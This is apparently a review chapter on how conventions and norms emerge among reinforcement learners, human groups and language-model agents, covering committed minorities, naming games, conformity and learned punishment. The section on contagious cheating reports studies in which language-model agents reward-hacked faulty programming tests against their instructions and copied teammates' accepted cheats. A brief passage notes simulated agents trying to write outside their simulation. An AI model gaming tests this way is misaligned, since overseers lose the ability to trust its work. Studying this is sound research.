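A fixed-strategy agent never changes its behaviour, whatever it earns. Before a convention has formed, very few such agents are enough to determine which one emerges. Franks, Griffiths and Anand (2013), in *Learning agent influence in MAS with complex social networks*, cite Sen and Airiau's finding that 4 fixed agents could lead a population of 3,000 to one of two conventions. When a population is almost evenly split, chance can tip it either way, but the four agents push it towards the same convention at every meeting.

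On a network, the position of the fixed agents matters too. Franks and colleagues compared fourteen measures of an agent's position and found four that predicted influence reliably across different networks. Typical networks had very few influential positions. The simplest useful measure is degree, the number of neighbours an agent has.

Finding the best-connected agents doesn't require a map of the whole network. Marchant and Griffiths (2017), in *Limited Observations and Local Information in Convention Emergence*, describe a search that repeatedly looks up the neighbours of the best-connected agent found so far. In tests on networks of scientific co-authors, Enron emails and Twitter connections, the search used less than 10 per cent of a network to place fixed-strategy agents almost as effectively as a method that used the whole network. According to *The Effects of Fixed-Strategy Agents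 on Local Convention Emergence in Multi-agent Systems*, a small number of these agents may be enough to steer a single community.

Removing an established convention takes many more fixed agents than establishing one. In *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) let 1,000 Q-learners with ten possible actions interact for 5,000 steps. They then made the best-connected followers of the leading convention always follow the second most common one, as one might pay people to change their behaviour.

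| Network | Fixed agents needed to replace the convention | Time that 40 fixed agents had to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 40 | 1,000 steps |
| Small-world | 40 (at least 70 for a complete change) | 1,500 steps |
| Random | 100 | Not tested |

The old convention collapsed when there were enough fixed agents, but with too few it lost only some followers around them and then stabilised. The change could outlast the intervention, but only if the fixed agents stayed long enough. On scale-free networks, when they returned to normal learning after 500 steps, the old convention recovered most of its followers, though a small group kept to the new one. When they returned after 1,000 steps, the new convention had already overtaken the old, and it kept its lead because its followers were meeting one another often enough to be rewarded for staying.

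Marchant and colleagues also tried to break a convention without choosing its successor, by giving the fixed agents a random mixture of seven unpopular actions. Breaking the convention took 100 fixed agents on scale-free networks and 200 on small-world ones, and nobody could predict which convention would emerge next. The new convention grew larger if the researchers removed the fixed agents after 2,000 steps, because those that stayed kept disrupting it.

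Fixed agents making up 4 per cent of a population can overturn a convention when they are the best-connected agents. In a scale-free network of the kind Marchant and colleagues used, the best-connected 4 per cent account for roughly a fifth of all link ends, so about one in five of an ordinary agent's neighbours is a fixed agent. Small-world networks lack such hubs, and in Marchant's later simulations overturning a convention there took about twice as many fixed agents.

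When Marchant increased the population in those simulations from 1,000 to 5,000, the number of agents needed to set a convention hardly changed, but the number needed to remove one on a scale-free network stayed near 3 per cent of the population, so it grew about fivefold. This makes sense if fixed agents only have to break a tie in an undecided population, but have to outweigh other agents' experience of an established convention to remove it.

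Removing a convention took 0.64 per cent of the agents in the Enron network and roughly 3 to 4 per cent in the other two real networks. That is over 200 agents for Enron and about 3,000 for Twitter, whereas Marchant and Griffiths used no more than 50 on any of these networks when they studied how to set a convention. The removal figures come from a somewhat artificial situation, because no convention was likely to form on these networks unaided and Marchant first had to create one with 500 fixed agents.

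Yang and colleagues found that in a game with three actions, 20 well-placed fixed agents out of 100 moved a supervised population from one good convention to another. When there were more actions to choose from, fixed agents introduced after a convention had formed failed to replace it.

### Tipping points in human groups

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention among people. They recruited 194 participants online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, the members met in random, anonymous pairs, and each typed a name for the person in the picture. Both partners earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and didn't know their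 group's size.

Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers' confederates then all began using the same new name and never gave it up. In five groups they made up at most 21 per cent of the population, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

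Ten groups are too few to locate the threshold exactly, but the result counts against earlier simulations that had put it at 10 per cent. Centola and colleagues do not expect the threshold to be 25 per cent everywhere. Their participants had no attachment to the name they had agreed on and lost only a few cents by changing it. People are often more attached to established conventions, which could make those conventions harder to change.

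### Why a quarter can be enough

A participant who knew everyone's choices and chose the best response would keep the old name until more than half of the others had abandoned it. But participants had to judge from the few partners they had met. In the model described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), each agent therefore remembers only the last M names it encountered and uses the most frequent one. With M set to about 12, this rule correctly predicted roughly 80 per cent of participants' choices.

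If a quarter of partners use the new name, an agent with a memory of 12 will find it there three times on average, but sometimes more by chance. The probability of finding it seven or more times is about 1.4 per cent, and the probability of a six-six tie is about 4 per cent. In either case the agent may switch to the new name. If it does, its partners encounter that name slightly more often.

A short calculation shows when this process runs away. Let C be the committed share of the population and x the share of all choices that go to the new name. Let F(x) be the chance that the new name is in the majority in an agent's memory, counting a tie as half. If x is to stay constant, it must satisfy

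x = C + (1 − C)F(x)

With C = 0.20, this has a solution at x ≈ 0.21. Fewer than 2 per cent of the uncommitted agents then use the new name at any moment, and as many switch back as convert. With C = 0.24, between 7 and 8 per cent use it. Once C exceeds about 0.242, the only solution is x = 1. Each group of converts then produces a larger one, until everybody has switched. In simulations of 1,000 agents, Centola and colleagues found the same threshold, 24.2 per cent.

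A longer memory reduces the effect of chance, so the threshold rises towards one half. With a memory of 100 meetings it is still only 40 per cent. It falls below 10 per cent if coordinating on the new name earns twice the reward of coordinating on the old one. Marchant's Q-learners also had short memories in effect, because with a learning rate of 0.25, the last four rewards from an action make up 68 per cent of the agent's estimate of its value.

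Chance samples can't fully explain human tipping points, because people also change conventions when they can see what everyone is doing. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (Ye, Zino and colleagues, 2021), 148 people played in 20 groups of 12, each with two to four computer players. After every round, participants saw how many of the others in their group had chosen each of two options. Once the group had settled on one option, the computer players switched to the other and stayed there. Sixteen of the 20 groups then switched too, usually abruptly.

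Participants tended to repeat their last choice, but they also followed trends. If everyone else had just switched to an option, a participant was 31 percentage points more likely to choose it. In the model that Ye and colleagues fitted to these data, a minority below 25 per cent could succeed if the others were sensitive enough to trends. However, the experiment's rewards made change more likely. A group earned its bonus only by reaching full consensus, which was possible only on the new option because the computer players never switched from it.

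### Movement, memory and time

In August 2026, Shymanski and colleagues published simulations that varied several of these conditions together. Each ordinary agent observes all its neighbours on a network at every step. It adopts whichever of two conventions it has seen more often in the current step and the previous M steps, and keeps its current convention if there is a tie. Committed agents start evenly spread across the network, and at each step each one swaps places with a random ordinary neighbour with probability m. Ordinary agents otherwise stay in place. Shymanski and colleagues note that committed minorities have also caused populations of language-model agents to switch conventions.

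Shymanski and colleagues define the threshold as the share of committed agents at which half the population, including the committed agents, follows the new convention at the end of the run. The following are some of the thresholds for 100 agents with a memory of five steps in runs of 200 steps.

| Network | No movement | m = 0.10 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, up to 4 neighbours | 35% | 12% | 11% |
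| Grid, up to 8 neighbours | 32% | 15% | 15% |
| Small-world, 4 neighbours on average | 28% | 12% | 10% |
| Small-world, 8 neighbours on average | 32% | 16% | 17% |

Movement makes so much difference because ordinary agents adopt the new convention only when they see it more often than the old one. Evenly spread committed agents rarely outnumber the old convention among an agent's four neighbours. If the committed agents don't move, nothing random happens after the start, so a population that has settled never changes again. If they do move, they occasionally gather around an ordinary agent by chance and convert it, and that agent then helps to convert its neighbours. When agents have more neighbours, a chance gathering is less likely to outnumber the old convention, so the denser networks in the table have higher thresholds once the committed agents move.

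Shymanski and colleagues write that even minimal movement reduces the minority needed to overturn a convention by an order of magnitude, but in the runs shown here it fell by a factor of about two to three. Larger reductions depend on giving the minority more time.

Across 432 combinations of settings, thresholds were clearly lower with more movement (rank correlation −0.69) and longer runs (−0.53). Memory raised the threshold, as in Centola and colleagues' model, but only weakly (0.15). Network type and population size hardly mattered. A longer run can offset the effect of memory. When committed agents moved in half of all steps, a population with no memory had about the same threshold after 200 steps as one that remembered ten steps had after 5,000.

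In most settings the new convention eventually took over completely, and Shymanski and colleagues conclude that tipping becomes effectively inevitable. Their fitted equation implies that doubling the committed minority cuts the time to full adoption by almost two thirds. But some agents will never give up the new convention and none are equally committed to the old one, so only the old one can permanently disappear by chance. They leave to future work the effects of punishment for breaking the old convention and of agents with a vested interest in keeping it.

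## Do language-model agents form conventions in the same way?

A language-model agent begins with many habits from training on a large amount of human text, whereas the learners described so far begin without preferences and acquire them from rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that writes the model's prompts and carries out its decisions. During an experiment, the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) usually stay the same. The agent adapts because the harness puts a record of the agent's past meetings into the next prompt, and deleting that record returns the agent to its starting state.

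This kind of adaptation can be very fast. A language model may reverse its choice after one bad meeting, whereas a Q-learner adjusts its estimates gradually.

### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language-model agents settle on a convention without being told to. The agents played a version of the drivers' game with ten options instead of two. In each step, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

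All the agents in a population ran the same model. Each prompt listed the agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices and payoffs. The researchers told the agents to maximise their own points. They described the game as 100 rounds between two players and did not mention a population, so an agent had no way of knowing that its partner kept changing.

Populations of every model agreed on a shared name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did so within 15 population rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. If a round contains as many meetings as there are agents, as in a later study by the same group, each agent had about 30 meetings in 15 rounds, compared with about 28 for Shoham and Tennenholtz's 100 simulated agents. Llama 3 populations also reached agreement with 200 agents, in a similar number of rounds, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

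Agreement of this kind doesn't require a language model. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied agents that each keep only a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list at random. If the hearer also has the word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. These agents also reach a global consensus, and their success rate rises along much the same curve as that of the language models.

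The result fits the definition of a convention, since each agent does best to use the common name as long as most others do. Anagnou and Salge point out that the experimenters supplied the agents' incentive by announcing the points and the goal of maximising them. The study therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when given an incentive, but not which conventions they would form without one. Most reinforcement learners also get their incentive from their designers, who write the reward.

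### Unbiased agents and biased populations

Sen's Q-learners settled on left and right about equally often. Language-model populations are much more likely to favor one option. When Ashery and colleagues offered only the letters Q and M, agents with an empty memory chose each about equally often, but the populations usually settled on M.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended with M |
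|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The effect also depends on the names. Llama 3 populations always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

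To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues examined how Llama 3.1 responded to different histories. After one meeting, the model nearly always played whatever its partner had played. It kept a successful name 99.4 per cent of the time and dropped a failed one 97.3 per cent of the time. Copying the partner favours neither letter, and the overall share of M was still 48.7 per cent.

After two meetings, agents no longer treated the two letters symmetrically. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. When the researchers swapped the letters in this history, the agent chose Q in only 45.1 per cent. Across the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time on average. From then on, agents who played M matched their partners more often, which reinforced the choice of M.

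The individual agents therefore choose without bias only while their memory is empty. Each one already leans towards M, but the lean appears only after a history of mixed results, so testing a fresh model with one question would miss it. Instruction training doesn't seem to be the cause, since a version of Llama 3.1 without it showed a similar lean after a single meeting.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with eleven pairs of words and four models. To study large populations efficiently, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that drew their choices from those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse individual preferences, or create new ones. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to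 "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Larger populations were also more predictable. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size that Flint and colleagues plotted and in every run at the largest. Chance can lead a small group to settle on the word its agents favour less, but its effects average out as the group grows, leaving the agents' bias to decide the outcome. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

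Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as a norm only if it could have turned out otherwise, so the same naming game produces a norm in populations below this size but not in those above it. They note that in some cases the losing word would also be stable if a population started with it. Such a population has a convention in Lewis's sense, even though its choice of word is predictable without running the game.

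### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in which every agent agreed on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. They looked for the smallest number of added agents that could convert all the rest.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
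| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A Llama 3.1 population that began by agreeing on Q abandoned it on its own. At the other extreme, the 16 Llama 2 agents were no longer a minority.

Memory length alone cannot explain these differences. Under the majority rule that Centola and colleagues fitted to human players, a memory of five meetings gives a threshold of about 17 per cent, or four agents in 24. Claude's threshold of five agents is close to that, and to the quarter that was enough in the human groups. Llama 3.1 agents also remembered five meetings, but their threshold was either far higher or zero, depending on which letter the population started with. Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings, for which the rule gives 11 per cent. It took about that share to overturn M, but a single agent was enough to overturn Q. These numbers are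 rough because they come from ten runs each, or three for Llama 3.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that large groups of AI agents had reached agreement without being told to (e.g. Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). They were covering *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which had just appeared in *Science Advances*. Each agent in the study starts with one of two meaningless opinions. At each step, one agent sees a list of all the others' current opinions and chooses again. The agent has no memory and receives no reward, and its prompt doesn't tell it to agree.

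De Marzo and colleagues summarised nearly every model's behaviour with one number, the majority force β. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Suppose 60 per cent of agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. With β = 2, an agent chooses that opinion with probability 0.69, and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, which is below the threshold of β = 1, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority shrinks.

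Complete agreement requires a stronger force, because an agent with β = 2 dissents in about 1.8 per cent of its choices even when all the others agree. That seldom matters in a group of 20, but in a group of 1,000 about 18 agents dissent at any time. To keep the expected number below one, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

In most of the models β also fell as groups grew, which limits how large a group can be and still agree completely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the value needed for complete agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Groups above the limit may still have a large, lasting majority, so the limits would be higher under the usual 90 per cent criterion for a norm.

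Studies disagree about why the force falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the decline to perception, because it found that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but read a weak one less reliably as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models lost little accuracy on simple counting tasks of different lengths, and they attribute the decline to the social content of the prompt. Newer models may not show this decline. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority force of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents.

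None of these agents gains anything by matching the others, so the experiment shows imitation, which can produce the same uniformity as a convention. Anagnou and Salge discuss a similar experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which a model saw several scripted participants all give the same wrong answer and often gave up its own correct one. The scripted participants couldn't react to the model, so Anagnou and Salge don't count the result as a norm. They suggest that the model learned to conform from text written by people for whom others' reactions did matter.

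Some evidence suggests that this habit involves more than a search for the right answer. In an experiment by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, models voted on questions that had no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. This sensitivity might support a real norm if other agents could reward or punish a vote, but they could not do so in either experiment.

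### Names that spread without a reward

In the naming game, researchers supply both the names and the reason to agree on one. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and colleagues looked for shared names where nobody had set such a task. They searched about 2.56 million messages for newly coined names and tracked how each name spread. Nearly 45,000 agents or accounts had written these messages, some on a public social network and the rest in simulations of two kinds, eight towns and 40 grid worlds.

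Agents coined many names in every setting, but few spread. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Exposure may not be the whole cause, because agents who work on the same thing see its name more often and also have more use for it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network.

The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. One burst of naming came after a town's agents tried to write outside their simulation. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026), a blog post that reuses the title of the 2006 paper, gives examples including "cold hands" for independent reviewers and "the ledger remembers" for the idea that past actions would count against an agent. Other agents adopted these expressions and soon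 used them without explanation.

Such a name is useful only if others understand it, so the few that spread are good candidates for conventions. The follow-up experiments support this. Agents invented labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and independent populations settled on different labels, so the models' habits did not determine the choice.

Usernames make a useful contrast because an agent gains little from choosing one that resembles other agents' names. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 names that agents gave themselves on a wiki. The agents built them from parts such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout", and 94 per cent of the parts in a name had already appeared in an earlier one. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it.

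When agents copy username parts in proportion to their recent use, a majority does not grow. A part that appears in 60 per cent of recent names will appear in about 60 per cent of new ones, whereas De Marzo's agents with β = 2 would have raised that share to 69 per cent. The popularity of a part therefore drifts, and nothing pulls the population back to an earlier favourite. The same model describes how human first names gain and lose popularity.

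### Is contagious cheating a norm?

Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They could submit honest code or report the fault, but the rules prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated.

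Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main reason was a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

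Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because the label acts as permission, or because the code shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Both seem to contribute. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code was the same. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

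The habit depended largely on the conversation context. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Of the agents whose first record had also been empty, 32 per cent did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared.

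Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, which accounted for a third of the observations, no agent followed the planted cheater. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends on the task, and Vaid tested only programming problems.

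Vaid describes an accepted cheat as supplying a "group norm", meaning what social psychologists call a "descriptive norm", which is what people see others doing. By the definitions used here, the agents were imitating a cheat that appeared to be permitted, not following a norm or convention. An agent that passes the test earns the same label whether or not its teammates cheat, so it has no coordination problem to solve. Teammates also did not penalise honesty. An automatic check approved the cheats, and it would have accepted the first one in an otherwise honest team.

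The closest thing to a social norm in these experiments was honest agents' use of chat warnings against cheating. In one experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. A warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and a second warning to 2. But once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. The warnings expressed disapproval but carried no penalty, and Vaid had arranged for the honest agents to send them.

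Agents also cheated in a DeepMind study described by the newsletter Import AI (2026). In the study, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems after being told in their prompt that cheating would lead to rejection and no credit.

### Which results carry over from reinforcement learners?

Among both reinforcement-learning and language-model agents, local rewards are enough to produce general agreement, and committed agents can overturn it. A long list of options hinders language models less than it hinders Q-learners. One likely reason is that the prompt shows language models which name their partner chose, whereas a Q-learner learns only that its own choice failed. The symmetry between equally good conventions carries over least well to language models, because even a small bias in the model can determine in advance which one wins.

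The effect of network structure on language-model agents remains largely unexplored. Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, so their results don't show whether subconventions would survive at the borders between clusters, as they do among simpler learners. Vaid found somewhat more cheating in random networks than in clustered ones (34 against 26 per cent), but the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

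The two names in a naming game have equal payoffs, and Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future work. Reinforcement learners often settle on a safe convention when a better but riskier one is available. Language models can read the payoffs in the prompt, as people can in the experiments that Zschache cites, so they might choose the better convention from the start, but their inherited preferences could equally well lead them to the worse one.

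In the naming games, all the agents in a population ran the same model. Flint and colleagues found that Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". Nobody has yet tested a population that mixes models from these two groups.

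## How do agents learn to punish and to comply?

In a payoff table, the punishment for breaking a social norm can be a single number, such as 2 points subtracted from a defector's payoff to represent onlookers' disapproval. But an agent in a grid world may see only coloured pixels and choose only between turning, stepping and firing a beam. To punish, it has to recognise the offender, get within range and aim. To comply, it has to work out which of its own actions provoked a punishment. In two closely related studies, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and several universities trained agents to do both.

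### Learning to avoid a poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that forage for berries. Each population has 12 agents with separate neural networks, which start with random weights. Eight agents at a time play an episode of 1,000 steps in a world of 33 by 12 squares. Berries come in 24 colours and are so abundant that the agents hardly compete for them. Every berry is worth 4 points, but the pink ones are poisonous. One hundred steps after an agent eats a pink berry, each further berry it eats is worth only 1 point.

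An agent would do better to avoid pink berries if it knew what they did. Köster and colleagues' agents discount future rewards by 1 per cent per step. For an agent that eats a berry every ten steps, losing 3 points per berry from 100 steps onwards is equivalent to losing about 11.5 points at once, nearly three times the reward for eating a pink berry. But by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten ten other berries and perhaps met several other agents, and nothing shows which of these events caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is even harder here because pink berries apparently do no further harm to an agent that is already poisoned. In populations without any rule about berries, agents never learned to spend less time poisoned.

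Punishment can help because it follows much sooner. In other populations, the researchers made the pink berry taboo. An agent that eats one becomes "marked", which means that the other agents see it change colour but it doesn't see the change itself. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at any other, and the payoff depends on whether the target is marked.

| Action | Points for the agent | Points for the target |
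|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry | +4 (+1 once poisoned) | – |
| Punish an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Punish a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

A successful punishment also removes the mark. An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), uses the same payoffs.

With these payoffs, an agent that fires without looking for the mark breaks even only if 57 per cent of its targets are marked, so it has to learn to recognise offenders. Occasional punishment is enough to make compliance worthwhile. Even if the berry were harmless, eating it would stop being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeded 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent. But agents that have just begun to learn may punish less often than that.

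Köster and colleagues compared five populations with no taboo, 15 with a taboo on the poisonous berry (the "important rule"), and 15 with that taboo plus an identical one on a harmless berry. They call the extra taboo a "silly rule", meaning a rule that people enforce although breaking it has no material effect of its own. Human examples include rules about what men may wear or which hand gestures are rude.

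Firing at unmarked agents harms both sides, and agents in the populations with taboos first learned to stop doing it. They then became better at hitting marked agents, so the number of justified punishments rose. That number later fell as agents learned to avoid the taboo berries, leaving fewer offenders to punish. The time that agents spent marked fell throughout, but the drop in taboo berries eaten is better evidence of compliance, because punishing offenders sooner also removes their marks sooner.

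After the initial learning, populations with either set of rules earned more in total than those without rules, even though every punishment reduces the pair's combined reward, by 20 points when the punished agent is marked. For part of the training, the populations with a silly rule earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage over the important rule alone in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The advantage in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

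The 2021 manuscript, which gives the same test results but numbers the periods differently, states that the silly rule improved total earnings only in the intermediate stages of learning. The rule helped agents avoid poison more consistently than it raised their earnings. The manuscript suggests that the burden of enforcing a useless rule, or a habit of moving too cautiously, may later have offset the benefit.

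### Why a pointless rule can help

Köster and colleagues' explanation is that agents can practise punishment only when somebody breaks a rule, and a second taboo produces more offenders early in training. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo berry it has eaten, so practice on one rule improves enforcement of the other. Compliance does not transfer in this way, because learning to avoid teal berries does not teach an agent to avoid pink ones. But skilled punishers make compliance easier to learn, because agents can more easily connect a punishment with the berry that caused it when the punishment is quick and reliable. The silly rule therefore benefits the group if faster learning about the poisonous berry saves more than the group loses through extra punishments and uneaten harmless berries.

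In a DeepMind blog post about the study, Köster and colleagues (2022) note that the benefit of a silly rule appears only because their agents have to learn enforcement and compliance as skills. An ordinary payoff table could not produce this result, because if agents can punish perfectly from the start, extra practice has no value and a silly rule is pure waste.

To find out what individual agents had learned, the researchers copied them at 20 points during training and placed each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. The copies had 30 steps to act and did not learn during the test. Copies from populations with a silly rule were faster to punish the marked agent and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry than those trained with the important rule alone. This fits the explanation well and rules out the possibility that agents avoided the berry only because of who was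 nearby.

Variation among populations provides weaker support. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in 15 populations. The manuscript had put it at −0.5 and suggested it was weak because all these populations punished so often that they differed little.

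The comparison between conditions is more convincing because the researchers chose which populations had the silly rule. However, it can't show that practice in punishing was the only cause. A second taboo also gives agents more experience of being punished, which the manuscript mentions as another opportunity to learn.

The design partly ensures that enforcement skill transfers between rules. Eating either taboo berry produces the same mark, so a punisher faces the same task in both cases and doesn't need to know which rule the offender broke. In human groups, detecting a violation is often the difficult part. Noticing that a colleague isn't wearing a tie is probably poor practice for noticing that the accounts are false, although confronting the colleague may take similar skills in both cases. The silly rule also did little harm, because it removed only one of 24 kinds of berry from a world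 with plenty of food. A taboo on a staple food could do more harm than the practice in enforcement does good.

Köster and colleagues chose which berries were taboo and gave agents a "hefty reward" of 15 points, worth almost four berries, for punishing offenders. They were not trying to explain where a rule comes from or why anyone would enforce it. In the populations without a taboo, agents always lost 20 points for punishing, and they gave it up faster than in any other condition. The experiment therefore does not show who would punish at a loss if the environment did not reward it.

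### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let the content of the norm emerge as well in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021; published in *Collective Intelligence* in 2023). Their agents can also hit one another with a beam, but the environment has no rule for who deserves it. An agent can punish whenever another is in range. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions across the group, including what the deciding agent saw at the time.

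These events are called public sanctions. The record of them is like gossip, or like a shared database in which cars log every honk of a horn. Agents don't have access to one another's rewards or strategies. Companies running competing fleets of cars, for example, might not want to reveal theirs.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a separate neural network that predicts whether the group would punish in a given situation. Let c be what the deciding agent saw, let z be 1 if it punished and 0 if it did not, and let Ψ(c) be the predicted probability of punishment. For M recorded decisions, the classifier adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

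L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

Suppose the classifier predicts punishment with a probability of 0.9. The decision adds 0.11 to the training loss if the agent punishes and 2.30 if it does not. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on what the classifier learns.

Punishments are much rarer than decisions not to punish, so a classifier could do well on this formula by always predicting "no punishment". In practice, Vinitsky and colleagues average over each kind of decision separately and weight the two averages equally. The classifier therefore learns to label a target as disapproved of if it attracts more punishment than average, even if it is rarely punished. Suppose agents punish at 2 per cent of all opportunities but at 3 per cent when the target is grey. With equal weighting, the ideal prediction for a grey target is about 0.6, so the classifier labels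 grey agents as disapproved of, although the group spares them 97 per cent of the time.

The classifier alone wouldn't change how agents behave, so the researchers added an intrinsic reward, which the designer supplies inside the agent on top of what the environment pays:

- **+α** if the agent punishes and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- **−β** if the agent punishes and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- **0** if the agent does not punish

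The agent therefore gains by punishing where its classifier predicts that the group would, and loses by punishing elsewhere. It loses nothing by ignoring an offender. It also receives no intrinsic reward for complying with a norm, but it has a selfish reason to comply, because other agents may hit it if it doesn't. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. If the agent is hit again while still marked from the first hit, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

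Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the Classifier Norm Model. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without the intrinsic reward.

### How a group can settle on the berry nobody prefers

One of the two test environments, Allelopathic Harvest, combines a coordination problem with a social dilemma. Sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow. An agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Half of the agents prefer red and the other half prefer green. Agents can replant a berry in a different colour. The more of the field a colour occupies, the faster each berry of that colour grows back, so the whole group benefits from planting a single colour. But the two halves prefer different colours, and planting takes time that each agent could spend eating.

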